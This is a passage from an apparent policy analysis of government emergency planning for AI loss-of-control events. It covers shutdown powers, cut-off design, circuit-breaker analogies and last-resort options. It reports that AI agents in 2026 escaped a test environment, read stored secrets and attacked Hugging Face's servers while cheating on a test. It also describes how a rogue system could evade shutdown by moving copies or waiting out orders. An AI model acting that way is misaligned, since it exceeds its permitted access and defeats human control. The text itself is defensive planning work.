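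China has gone furthest in making AI part of a general emergency system. Zhang and colleagues report that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. A general law on emergencies divides emergency management into prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. In September 2025, a national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI in guidelines that sort incidents into ten categories and four severity levels.

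The Chinese case shows that a state can place an unfamiliar danger within an existing chain of command. It is weaker evidence of how well that chain would work, because current Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. The additions Zhang and colleagues propose are also mostly preventive. Developers would commit in advance to safety measures that apply once a model crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Zhang and colleagues compare their focus to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, whereas a loss-of-control plan corresponds to a fire escape.

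### Pre-authorisation

Even when the law is clear, a minister may need hours to understand an event well enough to sign an order. With pre-authorisation, the minister agrees in advance that a named official may take a defined measure once a trigger is met. During the event, the official only has to judge whether the trigger has been met.

A short clause of this kind can settle most of the questions in the list above. For example, if a developer reported that it could not stop one of its systems, the duty officer at the national cyber centre could order any data centre in the country to disconnect the machines running it, for up to 24 hours. The officer would have to inform the minister at once, and the minister could cancel the order. If the officer did not answer within ten minutes, a deputy would have the same power.

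Authority granted in advance can still fail. An officer with the power to order a shutdown may hesitate for fear of personal blame, so the law should protect someone who uses that power in good faith. Data centre staff may not believe that a stranger on the telephone has the authority to shut them down, so they need a way to check the caller's identity. The authorisation also has to reach the people who carry it out. On 11 September 2001, the order to shoot down hijacked planes did not reach the pilots in time.

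Pre-authorisation makes most sense for measures that are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting some machines for a day. It is poorly suited to cutting power to a region, because people may die before a minister can cancel the order.

### Misuse of emergency powers

A power that officials can use quickly is also easier to misuse. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised this objection in October 2026, mainly about US state governors. It fears that alarm about AI will lead officials to invoke emergency powers before there is an emergency. In a poll it cites, 17 per cent of Americans thought it almost certain that advanced AI would destroy humanity, and another 46 per cent thought this significantly or moderately likely. When voters are that worried, a governor might gain popularity by shutting something down.

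Many state laws would make it easy to settle legal authority in advance. Legislators wrote them with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind, but often defined a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property. After declaring a disaster, a governor can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, some states argued over governors' emergency powers while governors were using them. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extended them. The Cato Institute considers these reforms reactive and needlessly partisan because they came after governors had used the powers.

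The Cato Institute concludes that states should set limits on emergency powers over AI now. Under its proposal, a governor would need an objective finding before acting, perhaps from a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. The declaration would lapse unless the legislature approved it within a short period, such as 14 days, and each renewal would require a new vote and new evidence. The law would also rule out the most sweeping tools, such as commandeering property. Although the institute distrusts emergency powers, it agrees with premise 3, that officials can settle triggers, scope and expiry beforehand. It wants them to do so early because legislators find it harder to bend the rules for or against someone when nobody knows which governor will hold the power or which company it will hurt.

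This reply is more convincing in American states with broad emergency laws than in Britain. In those states, writing rules for AI would mostly narrow powers that governors already have. In Britain, if the Centre for Long-Term Resilience is right, it would create powers that nobody has yet. A British critic could agree that limits are best written early and still prefer that the powers did not exist.

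The Cato Institute argues that its reforms would not stop a governor from responding in the first hours of an emergency. That is true of the vote and the expiry date, which only matter later, but the independent finding could delay the response. If the technical body needs two days, an event that does its main harm in six hours will be over before the governor may act. A law could avoid this by allowing a first order of 24 hours on the word of the developer or the duty officer, and requiring the independent finding for anything longer.

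A short first order also limits the cost of mistakes, which is the term *f × D* in premise 4. If a needless shutdown costs $50 million a day, happens once in a hundred years, and lasts the full 14 days, the expected cost is $7 million a year, not far below the $10 million that the plan cost in the earlier illustration. If the order expires after one day, the expected cost is $500,000 a year. The calculation assumes that the damage grows steadily. It also assumes that officials don't reissue the same order each morning, which is why the requirement of new evidence matters.

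### What officials can settle without knowing the event

The institutional items differ in how much they depend on the event.

| Item | What officials can fix beforehand | What they must leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts at agencies, developers and data centres | Names, deputies, a second means of communication, regular checks | Owners of machines that nobody expected to be involved |
| Contacts abroad | Who answers, what counts as an incident, what a warning must include | How much to tell a rival about a particular system |
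| Declaring an emergency | Who declares it, who acts in their absence, when the legislature votes | Whether this event is serious enough |
| Demanding information | The power, its limits and the deadline for an answer | Which questions to ask |
| Stopping a system | Who gives the order, to whom, and when it expires | Whether stopping it would do more harm than good |
| Evidence | A few general triggers | How to treat an event that meets none of them |

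General triggers are possible because some signs of trouble don't depend on the cause. One possible trigger is a developer's report that it can't stop its own system, which closely matches the definition of loss of control. But this only works if the developer knows the system is its own and is willing to say so. A second trigger could cover attacks of unknown origin, such as the same software spreading through several unrelated organisations whose staff can't remove it. Ordinary criminal attacks would sometimes set off this trigger too, which would be acceptable if the first response was a round of telephone calls, but not if it was a shutdown.

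The hardest decision is whether to stop a system that people rely on. If a hospital uses the system to manage its patients' drugs, disconnecting it could kill someone. The right choice depends on how dangerous the system has become and how well the hospital can manage without it, so planners can't make it beforehand. They can, however, name the person who will decide and require the hospital to say in advance how many hours it could operate with the system off.

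## Settling technical options, and making some of them automatic

Planners need to find out beforehand what each operator can switch off, which staff can do it, how long it takes, and what else would stop working. Otherwise, a duty officer with the power to order an AI system's disconnection may call the right data centre and find that the staff don't know which machines are running the system. The staff could disconnect the whole building, but it may also hold a hospital's patient records and part of a bank's payment system, and nobody on the call may know how long the hospital and the bank can manage without them.

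Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, who faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, also judged existing capabilities insufficient, according to Smith and colleagues. They wanted a detailed response plan before any crisis, along with more capacity for analysis and more resilient infrastructure.

### Four scales of shutdown

| Measure | Who carries it out | What it may miss | What else stops working |
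|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a model at its developer | The developer's engineers | Copies that the developer doesn't control | Services that the developer's customers have built on the model |
| Isolating a data centre | The data centre's operator | Copies running elsewhere | Everything else in the part that the operator cuts off |
| Restricting networks | Internet providers, often in several countries | Copies that can do harm where they already are | Card payments, communications, remote control of equipment |
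| Shutting down infrastructure | Grid operators and other utilities | Sites with their own power | Hospitals, water, food supply |

Stopping a model through its developer is easy and effective if the developer controls every copy. But once a developer has released a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download and copy them, and nobody can recall them. A government can then act only on the computers that run the copies, and it won't have a list of those. Even with an unreleased model, a developer may need days to find every version, as OpenAI did in July 2026. A plan could at least record which models have released weights and require developers to keep a current list of where the others are running.

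At a data centre, the operator has to choose what to cut. Cutting the network connection keeps an AI system from reaching other machines but leaves it running, so investigators can still examine it. Cutting the power stops the system but erases anything held only in memory. Asking the electricity company to cut the supply may do nothing for hours, because large data centres usually have backup generators. An engineer at the site could explain these options in ten minutes, but it would be better to ask before an emergency and to test the disconnection once, in case it cuts off the wrong customers.

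The two larger measures harm many people who have nothing to do with the AI system. Shops can't take card payments, and hospitals have to run on generators with limited fuel. Gruetzemacher warns that losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe supply-chain shocks, and that a loss of power could directly affect people on life support. Responders would also lose the networks they need to coordinate their work.

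Gruetzemacher thinks it unlikely that an event would call for closing just two or three data centres. An event that has spread beyond one data centre probably involves many agents or many copies, so the next level of response would be much larger. If he is right, the response also becomes much more disruptive at that point, and the hours in which one operator can still end the event matter far more than the hours that follow. This favours preparing the smallest measures first.

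### Gruetzemacher's three classes

Gruetzemacher sorts responses into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. Within each class, the measures depend on whether the event is accidental or adversarial. An accidental event arises from how systems interact or from people's dependence on them. In an adversarial event, an AI system intentionally works against human control.

| Class | Extent | Accidental events | Adversarial events |
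|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most one data centre | Automated kill switches, isolated test environments, points at which a person must approve the next step | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI tools that counter the rogue system |
| 1 | Serious restrictions on important infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns ordered by regulators, division of national networks into segments, emergency control of computing power | Shutdown of networks or parts of them, denial of computing power, a coordinated international response |
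| 2 | Widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure across borders | Shutdown of power and production |

Gruetzemacher assigns automatic cut-offs to accidental events because separating the systems should end the trouble. He models the cut-offs on the rules that halt stock trading, the relays that disconnect parts of a power grid when its frequency leaves the normal range, and the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. He reserves the slower, deliberate measures for adversarial events because an adversary can adapt to a response.

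He sorts accidental events further by how deeply AI is built into infrastructure and by their "speed and coupling", where coupling is how directly a change in one system forces a change in others. A fast event in which AI isn't yet deeply embedded resembles a stock market flash crash, where programs react to one another faster than people can follow. An automatic cut-off suits this case best. A fast event with deeply embedded AI is harder to handle, because the cut-off would also switch off things people need. In the slow and deeply embedded case, people lose control over years as their own skills decline. The recommended cut-off would be useless there, because no measured value would change suddenly enough to trigger it.

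Some of the measures in the accidental column aren't automatic either. A shutdown order, for example, has to be issued by a regulator. The framework's clearest examples of automatic cut-offs are all in Class 0, where they cause the least disruption.

Responders may also be unable to tell which column applies. The attack on Hugging Face looked adversarial, for example, although the agents were only trying to cheat on a test. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that his paper doesn't cover how to tell the difference during detection. Until responders can do that, the safest first step is one that makes sense in both columns, such as briefly isolating the affected machines.

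Gruetzemacher suggests moving up a class only when the damage from an event has reached roughly the amount that the next class of measures would cause. This is a sensible check on overreaction, but it makes the response late when an event grows fast. Suppose that a network restriction would cost $1 billion and that the damage from an event doubles every hour. When the damage reaches $1 billion, the restriction can no longer prevent any of it, though four hours earlier the total was only $62.5 million. Officials who wanted to act four hours earlier would have to rely on a forecast of the damage, and forecasts are wrong more often than counts, so an earlier trigger would cause more false activations.

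Gruetzemacher also wants cut-offs to fail safe, so that if the mechanism is compromised, the system it controls is disconnected by default. This is clearly right for an experimental AI agent. But if the system manages a hospital's drugs, a broken sensor could do the same harm as a mistaken order to disconnect it, so designers need to know what the system does before they decide which way the cut-off should fail.

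After disconnecting a system, responders still have to remove the threat. According to Gruetzemacher, if they lift containment before then, they will be exposed to the same threat again. He suggests restarting affected systems in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. The short orders discussed in the previous section also need this kind of follow-up. A plan that allows a 24-hour disconnection should specify who will examine the machines during that time. Otherwise, the officer will face the same decision the next day with no new information.

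Gruetzemacher generally rules out automatic triggers for Class 2 because of false positives, and wants both approval at the highest political level and very high confidence that the threat is real. He allows a narrow exception for an event that has already damaged people's ability to carry out containment, when an automatic cut-off with an extreme threshold might be useful. But a severe storm or an ordinary cyberattack can also leave officials unable to reach the people who run the infrastructure. A trigger based on lost contact would have to distinguish these events from a loss of control over AI without human confirmation.

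### Three options of last resort

Even with approval from the highest level, the most extreme measures may not work. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) assessed three options for countering an AI system that had spread around the world and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He chose options that could in principle work worldwide and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice.

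The first option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work, since buildings give considerable protection and it can't be fully tested without doing it. It could also cripple the power and communications that people would need to fight the AI system. Other nuclear powers could not tell it from a first strike and might retaliate.

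The second option is to shut down the internet. The internet has no central switch, and it was built to keep working when parts of it fail. Many organisations in several countries would have to act, and a capable system might still find ways to communicate. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the system, and people would then have to find and remove it without using the internet.

The third option is to release specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. These would do less collateral damage than the other two if they worked, but they are speculative, and people could lose control of them too. Gruetzemacher thinks such tools would be more useful after containment, for clearing out what remains of the rogue system, because they wouldn't immediately cut it off from the infrastructure it depends on.

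Vermeer concludes that none of the three options is likely to be reliable, that acting alone at short notice is risky and probably insufficient, and that prevention therefore matters most. He listed the assumptions that would have to hold for each option and judged how plausible they are. Little more can be done without trying the options out. Gruetzemacher was one of the paper's peer reviewers, so their agreement on the dangers of extreme measures is not fully independent.

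The finding weakens the argument from speed for technical options at the top of the scale. Premise 3 fails there, because a government can't prepare a last resort when no reliable one exists. But the finding also supports planning ahead, since the risk of acting alone is a reason to talk to other governments beforehand, and Vermeer himself recommends planning before a crisis. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, so his pessimism doesn't extend to them. He notes that where responders can identify specific targets, such measures would probably be better than a nuclear pulse.

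### Trading halts in the United States

American stock exchanges have had automatic market-wide cut-offs since 1988. Under the current version, a fall of 7 per cent in the S&P 500 share index from the previous day's close stops all share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market for the day. The 15-minute halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of trading.

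According to Westlaw Journal's *2020 Hindsight*, falling prices had triggered a market-wide halt only once before 2020, in 1997. In March 2020, as the coronavirus spread, they triggered four, all at the 7 per cent level.

| Date | Time of the halt (New York) | S&P 500 at the close, compared with the previous close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | Down 7.6 per cent |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | Down 9.5 per cent |
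| 16 March | 9:30:01 | Down 12 per cent |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | Down 5.2 per cent |

The times and prices come from the MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges and their self-regulatory body wrote with advisers from trading firms at the request of the SEC's staff. The group concluded that the halts worked as intended and calmed the market without causing harm. Prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed, and every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. But on three of the four days, the index closed below the level at which the halt had begun. The halts gave people time to think but didn't remove their reasons for selling. The group was judging a mechanism that its own members run, and it couldn't observe how the same days would have gone without a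 halt.

The automatic halts were part of a larger plan. On each of the four days, as a halt became likely, the New York Stock Exchange opened a conference call and alerted an existing e-mail list of staff at exchanges, regulators and clearing houses. The call stayed open until all trading had resumed. Exchanges and trading firms also rehearse. The services that distribute market data run four tests a year, and the exchanges must take part in at least two. While preparing for a test in 2019, the main exchanges found that they had different plans for reopening on the morning after a full-day closure. They agreed on a common procedure in March 2020, before they had needed one.

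The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, which trades futures on the same share index, doesn't receive the automatic signal. Its staff heard the announcement on the call and halted trading by hand about a minute after each trigger, during which time roughly 4,400 contracts were traded. That is very fast for a human response, and it was possible because the staff were already on the line, the trigger was a published number that nobody needed to interpret, and they knew they were allowed to act. This is better evidence for premise 2 than anything in the AI incidents of 2026, because with those matters settled, the decision took almost no time. But such a fast response was possible only because everyone could see the fall coming.

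The exchanges needed several attempts to find good thresholds. *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), published by the US stock exchange IEX, describes an earlier episode in which the halt did not trigger, though the consensus was that it should have. The exchanges then narrowed the thresholds. The MWCB Working Group later considered lowering the first threshold again, to 5 per cent, but decided against it because the industry had also experienced triggers that were set too low.

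### China's four days

China's regulators introduced a similar rule on 1 January 2016, after a crash the previous summer. A change of 5 per cent in the CSI 300 share index, up or down, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a change of 7 per cent ended it for the day. On Monday 4 January, the index reached the first threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the second at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading had resumed. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so trading lasted only about a quarter of an hour that day. According to the CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016), this was the shortest trading day in the Chinese market's 25-year history. The regulators suspended the rule from the next day, after it had been in force for only four trading days.

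Many commentators blamed the rule. Economists had already described how such a rule could cause prices to fall, through what they call the magnet effect. An investor who expects a halt may sell early for fear of being unable to later. If enough investors do so, they push the price down to the threshold and cause the halt they were trying to avoid. The Chinese thresholds seem well suited to produce this effect, because after the first halt a further fall of two percentage points would prevent investors from selling until the next day. Under the American rules, the gap between the first two thresholds is six points, and the second halt lasts only 15 minutes.

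The most detailed support comes from Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*. They compared minute-by-minute prices of Chinese index futures on the four days with the rule and on the last ten trading days before it. In the main series, prices jumped in 0.48 per cent of minutes without the rule and in 1.60 per cent with it, and the jumps with the rule were more than twice as large. Jumps also became more likely as the index approached the first threshold, even after controlling for recent returns, volatility and how easily investors could trade. In a separate period when the rule wasn't in force but the index moved far enough to have triggered a halt, being close to the 5 per cent mark didn't significantly change the likelihood of a jump. Demand for immediate trades rose before a halt while the supply of offers stayed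 about the same, which is consistent with investors hurrying to get out.

This supports a narrower claim than the one the commentators made. Jian and colleagues found that the threshold affected sudden jumps in prices, but they found no effect on the general direction of prices or on ordinary volatility. The main series had ten jumps during the four days, which is a small sample. The researchers also excluded everything after each day's first halt, so their test doesn't cover the minutes between 5 and 7 per cent, when the selling was fastest. As they point out, nobody can observe what the market would have done without the rule.

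Investors may have had another reason to sell. Monash Lens' *Just another bad day in the office for China's lonely stock traders* (2017) reports that a six-month ban on sales by large shareholders was due to expire on Friday 8 January. Some analysts expected these shareholders to sell more than 1 trillion yuan of shares, and anyone who believed this would have wanted to sell first. The expiry date was already public, so it could have moved prices even if, as Jian and colleagues say, there was no major economic news in those four days.

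Other research is divided. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Kim, Suardi and Zhao conclude that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility by delaying price adjustment. Wong, Kong and Li studied the same halts in *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, and called the existing empirical evidence for the magnet effect "scanty". For the American halts of March 2020, the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry body, found that traders tended to hold back just before a halt rather than rush to trade. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the threshold, though it also cited the New York exchange's view that on three of the days the market had settled near the 7 per cent mark. On 16 March the index crossed the threshold one second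 after opening, which left hardly any time for a rush during the session.

The Chinese rule probably made a bad week somewhat worse, more because of its design than because it was automatic. Regulators had also announced the final rule only four weeks before it took effect, so a flaw in its thresholds first showed up in a falling market.

### Choosing what an AI cut-off would measure

An automatic cut-off is harder to design for AI than for a stock exchange, because no index measures how far an AI system has escaped control. An exchange can use the S&P 500, a single number calculated every second, and a fall of 7 per cent means the same thing to everyone. A designer of an AI cut-off could measure the number of machines running a model, the computing power an account uses, or the number of connections from a test environment to the outside. But a change in any of these can have an innocent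 explanation, such as a sudden rise in computing power because a product has become popular.

Automatic cut-offs are easiest to set for values that should be zero. An isolated test environment should have no connections to the public internet, so a cut-off could stop the test at the first one. On 8 July 2026, this would have interrupted the agents more than three days before they ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, if the monitoring had registered the connection. If the cut-off had been triggered by mistake, OpenAI would have lost some hours of testing.

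The magnet effect could occur with AI too, because it requires only that somebody expects the cut-off and gains by acting first. If a cloud company announced that it would disconnect a region once a certain number of machines were affected, customers might rush to move their work elsewhere as the number rose. The rush would add traffic and make the event harder to follow, and it might spread the problem to other regions. A system resisting control might also act sooner if it had access to the threshold, which is one more reason to keep people in charge of adversarial events. Keeping the exact threshold secret would reduce both risks, but would make it harder for operators to prepare for the cut-off and for the public to judge whether it was reasonable.

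### The cost of false activation

In the earlier expected-value example, a plan saved $14.5 billion per event. If the yearly chance of an event is 1 per cent, the plan saves an expected $145 million a year, or $125 million after its yearly cost of $20 million. Suppose the plan includes a prepared shutdown that would do $10 billion of damage if it happened by mistake, and the yearly chance of such a mistake is also 1 per cent. The expected damage is $100 million a year, which reduces the plan's net value to $25 million a year. If the yearly chance of a mistake were above 1.25 per cent, the country would be better off without the plan.

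Automating the shutdown could avert harm in events too fast for people to respond to, but it would also remove a human check on false alarms. In the same example, a fifth of events were too fast for any human decision, and the plan averted no harm in them. If an automatic shutdown averted 40 per cent of the $100 billion of harm in each of those events, it would add $8 billion to the plan's benefit per event, averaged over all events, or $80 million a year. Suppose also that a person who had to confirm the shutdown would catch nine out of ten false alarms.

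| Millions of dollars a year | A person confirms | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | 145 | 225 |
| Cost of the plan | −20 | −20 |
| Expected damage from false activations | −10 | −100 |
| Net value | 115 | 105 |

Leaving the decision to a person comes out slightly ahead, but someone with different assumptions could reasonably disagree. If the yearly chance of an event is 2 per cent, the harm averted doubles and the automatic version comes out ahead, at $330 million against $260 million.

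The result is much more robust for the most destructive measures. If a mistaken shutdown did $100 billion of damage, the automatic version would lose $795 million a year at a 1 per cent chance of an event, and $570 million at 2 per cent. At 1 per cent, the version with human confirmation would still be worth $25 million. This supports Gruetzemacher's warning about Class 2, unless fast events are very likely or could do far more than $100 billion of harm.

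A 1 per cent yearly chance of false activation may also be too optimistic for an automatic trigger. A trigger that checks a value every minute makes 525,600 checks a year. To keep the yearly chance down to about 1 per cent, it could activate wrongly no more than once in roughly 53 million independent checks. Demonstrating that error rate would require either a very long trial or a very simple trigger.

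By the same arithmetic, the case for automating small measures is strong. Suppose a cut-off isolates part of one data centre for 15 minutes and activates falsely ten times a year, costing $200,000 each time, or $2 million a year. With a yearly chance of 1 per cent, the cut-off pays for itself if it averts just 1 per cent of the harm in events that are too fast for people. The American trading halts also cause little disruption. They last 15 minutes, and the options exchanges simply cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the four halts.

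These figures leave out how staff would react to frequent false activations. With ten a year and one real event a century, staff would see a thousand false activations for every real one, and might come to ignore the cut-off, as Knight Capital's staff did with their warning e-mails, or switch it off. A cut-off that activates this often should restart the machines automatically and alert staff only when the value stays above the threshold.

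### Where to put the human decision

Speed is therefore a good argument for automating only those measures that do little harm and are easy to reverse. For example, only automatic filters could have limited the Slammer worm, and administrators can remove a mistaken filter within minutes. Before cutting power to a region, it is usually worth waiting the few minutes or hours that a human decision takes, because a false activation may cause deaths, which cannot be reversed.

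Planners can often split a single measure into an automatic step and a human decision. A cut-off could isolate the affected machines for 15 minutes while it telephoned the duty officer, who could then extend the isolation to 24 hours under the power described in the previous section. If the officer did nothing, the machines would reconnect. OpenAI's rule has the opposite default, since staff should pause an activity unless they can show within half an hour that the alarm was false. The default should depend on whether wrongly reconnecting or wrongly staying disconnected would be worse. Reconnecting by default suits a hospital system, but not a test of a new model's hacking abilities.

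This division leaves no good response to events that move too fast for people to decide anything but can be stopped only by measures too damaging to automate. For example, no low-damage cut-off can reach copies of a released model on thousands of private computers, and Vermeer's assessment suggests that the more damaging measures might not stop them either. For such events, people have to act earlier, by preventing the escape or deciding not to release the weights.

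Governments can also reduce the harm that some measures would cause. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing food supplies, medicines and power systems to withstand a shutdown, and expects leaders to be more willing to order one if they know that the harm is manageable. In the first calculation above, halving the damage from a mistaken shutdown would be worth $50 million a year. For instance, if a hospital kept an up-to-date copy of its patient records on site and practised working from it, disconnecting the nearby data centre for 15 minutes could do little enough harm to be automated.

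## The objection that the plan will not fit the event

Planners have to prepare for an event they imagine, and the one that happens may be different. A government might prepare to disconnect stolen copies of a model from commercial data centres, then find that the system out of control is one that a dozen ministries use every day. Nobody would dare to sign the disconnection order it had prepared, because those ministries would lose the system.

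Critics can argue that if the planners imagined the wrong event, responders may lose time on instructions that don't apply. The plan may also reassure ministers and the public without giving anyone the ability to carry it out. An AI system that resists control might read the plan and work around it. These possibilities count against premise 3, that officials can settle matters without knowing the details of the event. They also add a downside to premise 4, because a plan that doesn't fit can be worse than none.

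The harm done by a plan that doesn't fit the event depends partly on how soon people abandon it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plan saves 10 hours when it fits and wastes 2 hours when it doesn't. If every hour is equally valuable, the plan saves time on average as long as the chance of a fit is above 1 in 6. If staff can drop an ill-fitting plan after half an hour, the chance need only be above about 1 in 21. A government can therefore benefit even from a plan that probably won't fit, provided that people are free to depart from it. The calculation leaves out any effects the plan has before the event, such as making ministers complacent, and it doesn't apply to a slow loss of control, in which a few hours make no difference.

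### Fantasy documents

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that nobody had experience managing. His cases include oil companies' promises to collect 10 million gallons spilled at sea, and plans to evacuate Long Island after a nuclear meltdown. He calls such plans "fantasy documents" and argues that organisations use them mainly to persuade outsiders that a dangerous activity is safe and that experts are in charge.

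One of his cases counts against treating contacts and authorities as the safe part of a plan. Guillén (2001), reviewing the book, describes the US Postal Service's preparations for nuclear war. Officials had set out the lines of command, who would replace those who died, and what transport would be available. When a congressional committee examined the plan in the early 1980s, its members asked which survivors would be writing letters or paying bills. The Postal Service may have settled its chain of command, but the people in it would have had almost nothing to do.

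Clarke also explains that sensible people come to write such plans by likening a rare disaster to familiar ones, which makes it look manageable. Electricity companies based their plans for nuclear accidents on blueprints that had worked for natural disasters. Advocates of loss-of-control plans similarly borrow from cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness. This is reasonable where both emergencies need the same thing, such as a duty officer who answers the telephone. But a government's success against ordinary computer worms would not be good evidence that it could remove a capable AI system from machines all over the world.

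According to Guillén, Clarke wavers on whether fantasy documents do any harm. In some places Clarke seems to hold that they have no effect on how organisations work. Elsewhere he argues that they make people less vigilant, discourage learning and weaken prevention, because staff believe that someone has an effective plan for failure. Guillén suspects that the documents do cause this harm, but thinks Clarke needed to support this view better. He also notes that Clarke doesn't dismiss all planning, and that Clarke discusses several disasters that realistic planning made less severe.

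One way to tell a realistic plan from a fantasy is to ask when somebody last carried out its hardest step. In a loss-of-control plan, that step might be finding every copy of a model, or disconnecting part of a working data centre without cutting off the wrong customers. If nobody has ever done it, the planners should write that down. Clarke thinks society would be safer if organisations admitted what they can't control.

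### A plan that an AI system can read

Language models learn from public text, so a published plan could end up in the training data of the system it is meant to stop. Keeping the plan secret might not help much. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents read hundreds of the company's stored secrets before anyone stopped them, and a confidential plan on the same network would have been no safer than those secrets.

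A hostile system would gain more from reading some parts of the plan than others. With the contact list, it could imitate a caller or block the lines. If it knew that an emergency order lapsed after 24 hours, it could stay inactive until then. It would gain most from the technical options, because it could see which data centres were ready to be disconnected and move its copies elsewhere beforehand.

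Planners can reduce these risks without keeping the whole plan secret. The government should publish who may order a shutdown and for how long, because citizens need to know this. It can keep the list of prepared sites confidential, and responders can keep telephone numbers and passwords on paper. A system that moves early to avoid a shutdown also risks being noticed, because copying a large model to new machines creates network traffic.

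This form of the objection assumes an opponent trying to defeat the response, but the agents of 2026 mostly weren't trying to do that. In an accident among interacting systems, perhaps none of them would read the plan. The objection is therefore a reason to store a plan carefully and to have more than one technical option, but little reason not to write one.

### 11 September 2001

American officials had a protocol for hijackings in 2001, and it was for the wrong kind of hijacking. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, found that it rested on three assumptions:

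- The aircraft would be easy to identify and would not try to disappear.
- There would be time to go through the chains of command of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control, and of NORAD, the joint air defence command of the United States and Canada.
- The hijackers would not be planning to use the aircraft as a missile.

Under the protocol, a controller would tell a supervisor, and the report would go to FAA headquarters, then to the Pentagon and the office of the Secretary of Defense. If officials there approved, a fighter would follow the aircraft from five miles behind and watch it.

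None of the assumptions held. On three of the four planes, the hijackers turned off the transponder, which broadcasts the aircraft's identity. They didn't need to read the protocol to think of this, since it is an obvious step in hiding an aircraft.

At about 8:25 a.m., a controller in Boston realised that hijackers had taken over American Airlines Flight 11. FAA headquarters heard of a possible hijacking by 8:32 but didn't ask the Pentagon for a fighter. At 8:34, staff at the Boston centre stopped waiting and began calling the military themselves. They tried a fighter base in Atlantic City, among other places, not knowing that the military had stopped using it for air defence. They reached the Northeast air defence sector at 8:38, about nine minutes before the plane hit the World Trade Center. The sector's commander asked his superior for permission to launch fighters, and the superior later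 recalled telling him to go ahead and "get authorities later".

A better plan would probably not have saved the North Tower. The fighters took off 15 minutes after the call, from a base 153 miles from New York. If the controller had been able to call the sector directly at 8:25 and the other steps had taken just as long, the fighters would have taken off at 8:40. To reach New York before the plane hit, they would have had under seven minutes and needed to average nearly 1,400 miles an hour. The sector also didn't know where the hijacked plane was, and nobody had given the pilots permission to shoot.

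The delay the protocol caused is easier to see with United Airlines Flight 93, because there was more time. FAA headquarters learned of that hijacking by 9:34. At about 9:36, the Cleveland centre offered to call a nearby military base. The FAA's national Command Center replied that people much higher up had to decide. At 9:49, the Command Center asked headquarters whether to request fighters, and an official answered that "everybody just left the room". Nobody at headquarters made the request. The passengers fought back, and the plane crashed at 10:03, four minutes before the air defence sector first heard of the hijacking. The Cleveland staff had kept to the protocol. The Boston staff, who broke it, had given the military nine minutes' notice.

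Earlier notice might still not have been enough. Before that day, officials understood that only the president or the Secretary of Defense could order an airliner shot down. Shortly after 10:10, the air defence sector was still telling the fighters over Washington that they had no clearance to shoot. The Commission estimated that Flight 93 was about 20 minutes from Washington when it crashed, so it could have arrived at around 10:23 if the passengers had not revolted. Participants in the White House video conference received confirmation of the president's authorisation at 10:25, although officials were already passing orders through the Pentagon.

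The fighters that took off from Langley in Virginia had a routine, generic flight plan meant to get them out of local airspace quickly. Partly because of it, they flew east over the ocean when their commanders wanted them near Baltimore.

Civilian controllers improvised with much more success. At 9:25, the Command Center ordered a stop to all departures while executives at FAA headquarters were still discussing whether to do so. At 9:42, after hearing on the news that a plane had struck the Pentagon, its operations manager, Ben Sliney, ordered every aircraft to land at the nearest airport. About 4,500 soon landed without incident.

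When officials shut down American airspace on September 11, they used key procedures from a 1971 plan for controlling air traffic in a national emergency, without formally invoking it, according to the aviation magazine AIN's *Shutdown of National Airspace System Was 'Organized Mayhem'* (2001). The National Archives' *Shutting Down the Sky* (2021) calls this the first unplanned shutdown of American airspace, but "unplanned" therefore needs some qualification. Controllers guided planes to airports every day, and the Command Center could already reach every facility. Sliney's order was new, but the people who carried it out used skills, equipment and working relationships they already had.

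### Influenza and the coronavirus

When the coronavirus reached Britain in 2020, the government's only pandemic strategy was one officials had written for influenza in 2011. In *Module 1 report*, the first from the public inquiry she chairs, Hallett (2024) found four main flaws in the strategy. Officials had paid too little attention to preventing infections, considered only one type of pandemic, given little guidance on how strong a response should be, and provided no effective economic strategy.

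Britain's pandemic strategy was meant to be adaptable to diseases other than influenza, and one description of the approach was "ready for flu, ready for anything". It is therefore too simple to say, as many people did, that Britain had prepared for influenza and got a coronavirus. The more basic mistake was to assume that a new virus would spread through the country whatever the government did. Planners expected half the population to fall ill and up to 2.5 per cent of those people to die, which in 2020 would have meant as many as 837,500 deaths. They planned to cope with deaths on this scale and gave little thought to preventing them.

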